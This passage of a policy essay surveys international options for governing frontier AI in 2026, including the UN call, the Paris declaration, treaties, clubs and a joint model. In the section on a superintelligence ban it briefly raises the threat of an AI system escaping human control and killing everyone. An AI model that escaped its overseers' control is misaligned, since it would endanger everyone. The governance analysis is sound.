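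The signatories ask companies to adopt safety protocols that require testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to develop common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region gain expertise. They also ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

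That institution could become the centre of a treaty, but the call commits nobody to one. It is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). "Convene" is also a weak verb, because states could meet after a model crossed a threshold and then fail to agree on what to do about it.

The organisers, Finnish president Alexander Stubb and Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, avoided asking for a slowdown. Stubb told Politico that he hoped the United States and China would join. InfoCom reports that he would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open so that doubts about the UN would not deter governments. Støre made the same nuclear comparison, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

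China was not among the first signatories, although it had supported discussing such an institution in its 2023 initiative. Britain and France were not among them either, but both signed the Paris declaration in November, as did Japan and Sierra Leone. In total, 24 countries have now supported at least one of the two texts.

The Paris text places lighter demands on governments than the September call does, but heavier ones on companies. The developers that signed it promise to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories recognise the value of a common way to classify incidents, and will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law must clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

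The declaration's wording was still changing on the day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and says the document "is being updated". Its urgent priorities do not include verification, but those in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch government's copy do. Verification was easy to add to the list because nobody had to specify who would verify what.

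*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety centre CeSIA says the text lacks means of enforcement. That seems fair, since a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises to foreign governments about models they use only in-house, which is more than the EU AI Act requires of them.

### Company heads at the Security Council

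Two days after the September call, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, the Associated Press reported. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published earlier that month, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global co-operation. Altman agreed that companies should pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

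Both companies' warnings deserve some weight because a slower race could cost them money. But the companies are also asking for rules that would bind their competitors, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. Governments can test the companies' sincerity by asking each one which rules it would accept if its rivals did too, then writing those rules into law.

Because of the American and Chinese vetoes, the Security Council is a better place to be heard than to get a decision.

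### Four positions

People who want a ban on superintelligence argue that developers should have to show that they can control it before they build it, because if a system escapes human control and kills everyone, nobody can learn from the mistake. Developers can't show this now. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November essay that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Wang himself wanted researchers to depart from the "default path".

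A ban needn't be permanent. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. People could keep using today's models in the meantime.

A ban on superintelligence is difficult mainly because nobody knows how to recognise superintelligence before it exists. The ban therefore has to limit a proxy, such as training compute, and will also stop harmless models. The United States and China both need to join from the start, because either could build the banned system alone.

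Governments could sign a conditional treaty, such as the one Scholefield and colleagues propose, without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Their disagreement makes the bargain easier. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can expect models to pass the tests, in which case its companies lose little, while a worried government gets a promise that development will stop if models fail.

When a model fails a test, it may already be worth a great deal, and its home government will be tempted to dispute the result. Current tests are uncertain enough to give that government plausible grounds. The parties would therefore have to agree beforehand on which test to use, who runs it and how long a pause lasts during an appeal.

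One argument for national rules is that they work sooner than a treaty. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objects to the September call because a global agreement takes years to negotiate and companies can carry on as before in the meantime. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the US government could enforce existing laws now, including those against hacking, and make developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives, or of fines in the billions, would soon end irresponsible behaviour.

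National rules can also help bring about a treaty. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. The ban gave American manufacturers a reason to want similar rules for their foreign rivals. An American licensing law could have the same effect on AI companies. But without such a law, Europe's laws can't stop a dangerous training run in Texas, and prosecutors usually act only after the damage is done.

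Opponents of a global regulator worry about the power it would hold. White House official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. An authority that can forbid training everywhere would have to inspect data centres and perhaps watch researchers. A government or company that gained control of it could keep rivals out of one of the world's most valuable industries. Nobody could escape its rules by moving abroad, as they can with a national regulator. If the authority also ran the only permitted frontier project, its staff might have more power than most governments.

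The risk that a treaty would concentrate power is a good reason to limit what an international body may do. Inspectors could report violations and leave penalties to member countries, and no body should both license developers and build models. That risk is a weaker reason to have no treaty, because the AI race also concentrates power in a few companies and in the US and Chinese governments, which can give them orders. But it is a full objection to a council that could order military strikes or forbid research.

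Of the four options, the conditional treaty seems most likely to attract governments that disagree with each other, and national rules seem most likely to give that treaty working regulators. Neither helps much against a danger that arrives before tests can detect it.

### A framework convention

States could agree on general duties first and set limits later, as they did for climate change. Nearly every country joined the 1992 UN climate convention, including the United States, whose Senate approved it within months. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution opposing any protocol that would seriously harm the US economy or require cuts in American emissions without also binding developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set targets for rich countries but not for China, and the United States never ratified it.

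Similarly, the United States and China could both join an AI framework convention without either accepting a limit. If only China joined, the parties might agree on incident reports and common test methods, which Chinese developers would have to use. But China would be very unlikely to stop training runs of a kind that American companies could continue.

If the United States and China both stayed out, the convention would still be useful for measures that protect people in the countries that adopt them. The United States signed the 2003 tobacco control convention but never ratified it, yet health warnings and advertising bans still protect people in the countries that have them. Similarly, a duty to name an office that answers incident reports would help Australia, whereas a limit on Australian training runs would achieve almost nothing. The members would also have a text ready if an accident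 persuaded either country to join.

### Several overlapping bodies

Governments already divide their work on AI among many forums. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in 2024 as a group of government testing bodies that included the United States but not China. The UN's scientific panel and annual dialogue are open to a wider membership, and the United States and China also have a bilateral channel.

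This arrangement lets cooperation continue even if a country refuses to join one of the bodies. If China stayed out of a body that develops tests, the United States could still take part, while China worked with others through the UN. If both stayed out of a body that handles incidents, the remaining states could share what happened on their own networks and warn one another.

But overlapping bodies leave gaps, and governments can choose the forum whose rules suit them. None of these bodies can block a model. They are also a poor substitute for limits that have to cover everyone at once, because a state can join the body that handles testing and ignore the one that handles training.

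Countries that stay out of a treaty at first sometimes join later. China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 22 years after the treaty took effect. It could keep its weapons because the treaty recognises the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. If the United States or China took that long to join an AI treaty, the treaty would probably be regulating something quite different from today's models, and leading states might insist on keeping whatever they had built in the meantime.

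### A club of willing states

A smaller group of countries could adopt binding rules for its members and make compliance a condition of access to its markets. They could also pool their testers, require cloud companies to check large customers, and refuse to host developers that won't allow inspections.

If the United States stayed out, American companies would still want to sell to the club's members and could accept its rules by contract, as some have already accepted the Paris promises. US states can't make treaties, but California, where many of the leading developers are based, could copy the club's reporting rules into its law unless Congress overrode it. If the United States joined but China stayed out, the club would control most of the chips and could use them to bargain.

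If the United States and China both stayed out, the club would have one unusual source of power in chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands, which signed the September call and the Paris declaration, is home to ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Japan, which signed the declaration, also makes important chipmaking equipment. In theory, the two countries could refuse to supply factories that make chips for developers outside the rules.

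Carrying out this threat would be dangerous. China already can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so the threat would mainly affect American companies and their suppliers. The US government could also retaliate against allies that depend on it for defence.

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows what a club can achieve without the great powers, and how it can weaken. More than 160 states joined, though the United States, China and Russia did not. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and open international trade in them almost ended. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members near Russia left because they decided the ban put them at a disadvantage. Three of the five, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, are among the countries behind the September call.

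An AI club could face the same pressure. Members would find reporting duties and customer checks easy to keep, because these would put them at little disadvantage against a rival. A ban on frontier systems for their own armed forces would be much harder to keep if a hostile neighbour had such systems.

### Building a model together

Middle powers could also try to build their own frontier model, as Abecassis and colleagues propose. Money is not the main obstacle. If ten countries split the $3–5 billion estimated earlier for a 100,000-chip cluster, each would pay $300–500 million, plus more for power, staff and replacement chips.

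Catching up would be harder. Countries other than the United States and China have only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, and much of that already serves other customers. The project would probably need NVIDIA's chips, so the US government could delay it by withholding export licences. International projects are also slow when governments bargain over where to spend the money. Europe's Galileo satellites began offering services in 2016, 17 years after the project's first phase was approved.

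A joint model might be worth having even if it were a year behind the leading models. Hospitals and security teams could use it to keep working if a foreign government cut off their usual provider, and public testers could study a large model's internals without asking a company for access. These benefits would remain even if both the United States and China refused any treaty. If one of them joined, the joint model could offer members an alternative to the other's models.

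It would not by itself slow American or Chinese developers, and it might speed them up. A third competitor also makes trust harder. If each of two rivals has an 80% chance of keeping to its limits, and the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that both will.

The project could reduce this problem by following the rules its members want others to accept. It could declare its chips, let foreign inspectors check its training runs and publish what the inspections cost. American and Chinese officials could then see whether inspectors can do their work without stealing the project's methods. Neither government has much reason to be the first to test this on its own companies.
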